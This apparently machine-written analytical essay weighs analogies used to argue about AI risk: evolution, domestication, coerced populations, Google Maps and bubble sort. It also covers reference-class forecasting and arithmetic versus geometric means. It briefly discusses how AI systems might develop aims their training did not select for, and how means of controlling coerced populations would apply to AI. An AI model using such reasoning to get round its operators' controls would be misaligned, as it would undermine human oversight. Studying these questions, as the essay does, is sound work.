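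Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to a common version of this argument. In that version, evolution trained people in the ancestral environment, and they behave differently in the modern one, just as an AI system might behave differently after release. For example, a liking for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and now leads them to sweets. Pope points out that nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. A modern brain has learned in the modern world since birth, from its own rewards and from errors in predicting what it would see and hear. He concludes that an ancient and a modern person are like two copies of a system trained on different data. Such copies would be expected to behave differently, so he thinks the difference is weak evidence of how a single trained system will behave in new conditions.

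A defender of the comparison replied that genes are the most fixed thing about a person and are almost entirely a product of how well our ancestors did. Training also fixes a model's weights to some degree, and later changes, such as prompts and further training, have weaker effects. This reply has some force, but it compares the weights to a genome, and in another respect they are more like a brain, because they contain what the model learned from text. That includes facts such as the capital of France, which people learn rather than inherit.

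Pope's objection is strong against using evolution to predict how a model will behave after release. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that a process can select for a result without producing a mind that aims at it. Humans are an example of this, however we match the parts of evolution to the parts of training. But one example can't show how often this happens, and it may matter that training adjusts each weight separately, whereas natural selection could only favour or eliminate whole organisms.

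Barnett asked why nobody compared AI to learning within a human lifetime instead. That comparison would be more hopeful, because children often adopt many of the values of the people who raise them. But it also requires the same cause to be at work in children and AI, and children may inherit dispositions that make them easier to raise. Some critics thought optimists had examined this assumption no more carefully than pessimists had examined theirs.

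### When "AI is different" explains everything

Anyone can dismiss an inconvenient analogy by saying that AI is different. The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* argues that this reply has become so flexible that no evidence can count against it. It gives three examples of reassuring arguments and the usual answers to them.

| Reassuring argument | Usual answer |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years | A superintelligence would be more capable and less human |
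| People and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise anything | With enough intelligence, a system would find ways to do so |
| AI systems are not yet improving themselves, because computing power is the bottleneck | A more capable system would get round the bottleneck |

The essay finds the same habits behind these answers: placing superintelligence outside every group of past cases, assuming that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and finding a new difference whenever an analogy requires one. It argues that these habits are why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. It adds that historians still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, such as the end of slavery, so predictions about unprecedented systems that rest on general principles deserve even less confidence.

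A commenter that introduced itself as an AI agent replied that if people can't justify excluding AI from a group of past cases, they can't easily justify including it either. It concluded that people should be very uncertain, and that great uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution. Another reader accepted that history is a good guide to how quickly a technology spreads through the economy. But this reader thought that electricity and television not automating all mental work was a poor reason to think AI won't, because AI has a much clearer way of doing it.

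The essay identifies a real fault, which sceptics can also commit if they answer every report of unexpected behaviour with "it's still only software" and no longer let evidence change their view. The remedy is to name a specific difference, rather than just say "more capable and less human", and explain what it changes. People controlled coerced populations by keeping weapons from them, watching them, punishing them and exploiting their need for food. This sometimes failed, as when enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their rulers. An AI system doesn't eat, and anyone with access to its weights can copy it, but an operator can also switch it off or return it to an earlier version. Each of these differences affects a particular means of control.

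The claim about self-improvement is useful for a similar reason. It describes AI systems at a particular time, so later evidence can overturn it.

### Counting cases instead of choosing one

A more systematic way to show that a conclusion is probable is to count how often the outcome occurred across all comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Using one prevents people from citing only the chimpanzee or only the retriever, but they still have to decide which cases belong in it.

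The success rate of domestication, for example, varies widely with that decision. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild land mammals that are herbivores or omnivores, of which people had domesticated 14, or about 9%. In Eurasia they had domesticated 13 of 72, or 18%, and in Africa south of the Sahara none of 51. Someone who counted only animals that people had already bred for many generations would find a rate close to 100%. Each rate is correct for the group it covers, but none of them shows which group is the right comparison for training an AI system.

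Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe using reference classes. Within one reference class, the estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, and their weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, about 425 times smaller.

A simple example shows how the two averages can come so far apart. Take two estimates, 50% and 0.0001%. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by two, which gives about 25%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

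√(50 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.07

so the result is about 0.07%. The high estimate dominates the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives a very low estimate just as much influence. A reader who sees only "6%" or only "0.01%" would get a false impression of precision. Here the choice of average makes more difference than most arguments about which animal AI resembles.

### The same tests for four comparisons

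Anyone who uses an analogy to argue that a conclusion about AI is probable should be able to say which feature they are inferring, what causes it in the thing AI is being compared to, and whether AI has the same cause. They should also check whether an equally close comparison would support the opposite conclusion. The following table gives the inferred feature and its cause for a sorting program, Google Maps, evolution and a domesticated animal.

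| Source | Feature inferred about AI | What produces it in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Does only what its makers foresaw | A programmer wrote every step |
| Google Maps | Gives advice and leaves the action to people | Its developers gave it no way to drive the car |
| Human evolution | Has aims that its training didn't select for | Selection favoured results, whatever aims led to them |
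| Golden retriever | Is safe to live with | People bred generations of dogs for it |

Bubble sort illustrates well how a computer produces a result in small, definite steps. It is also a counterexample to the claim that every program gains new abilities with more computing power. It fails as a guide to what a language model can do because it lacks the cause given in the table. An interpreter is also a fixed program, so it is an equally close comparison, yet it supports the opposite conclusion.

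Google Maps can find the best option without acting on it, which is enough to refute the claim that every capable system must be an agent. Whether AI will remain an adviser depends on what developers choose to build, and many have chosen to build agents. Knight Capital's trading software was also an ordinary program, and it placed orders by itself.

Evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that a system selected for a result will always have that result as its goal. It also makes the possibility of misplaced aims in AI worth investigating. Advocates who use it to assign a high probability to disaster also have to show that training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the mismatch between goal and result, and that childhood learning, where the outcome is often better, is a worse comparison.

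Golden retrievers show that selection can make an animal with sharp teeth and a non-human mind safe in most homes. They are a counterexample to the claim that a non-human mind must be hostile, just as chimpanzees are a counterexample to the claim that kind treatment is always enough. But retrievers are a weak basis for predictions about AI. Breeders had thousands of years, and they could see how a dog behaved with the family as well as in front of a judge. A dog that turned out badly could bite someone, but it couldn't copy itself or write code. To support a stronger prediction, developers would need evidence that a model that behaves well in their tests also behaves well elsewhere, and that evidence would make the analogy unnecessary.
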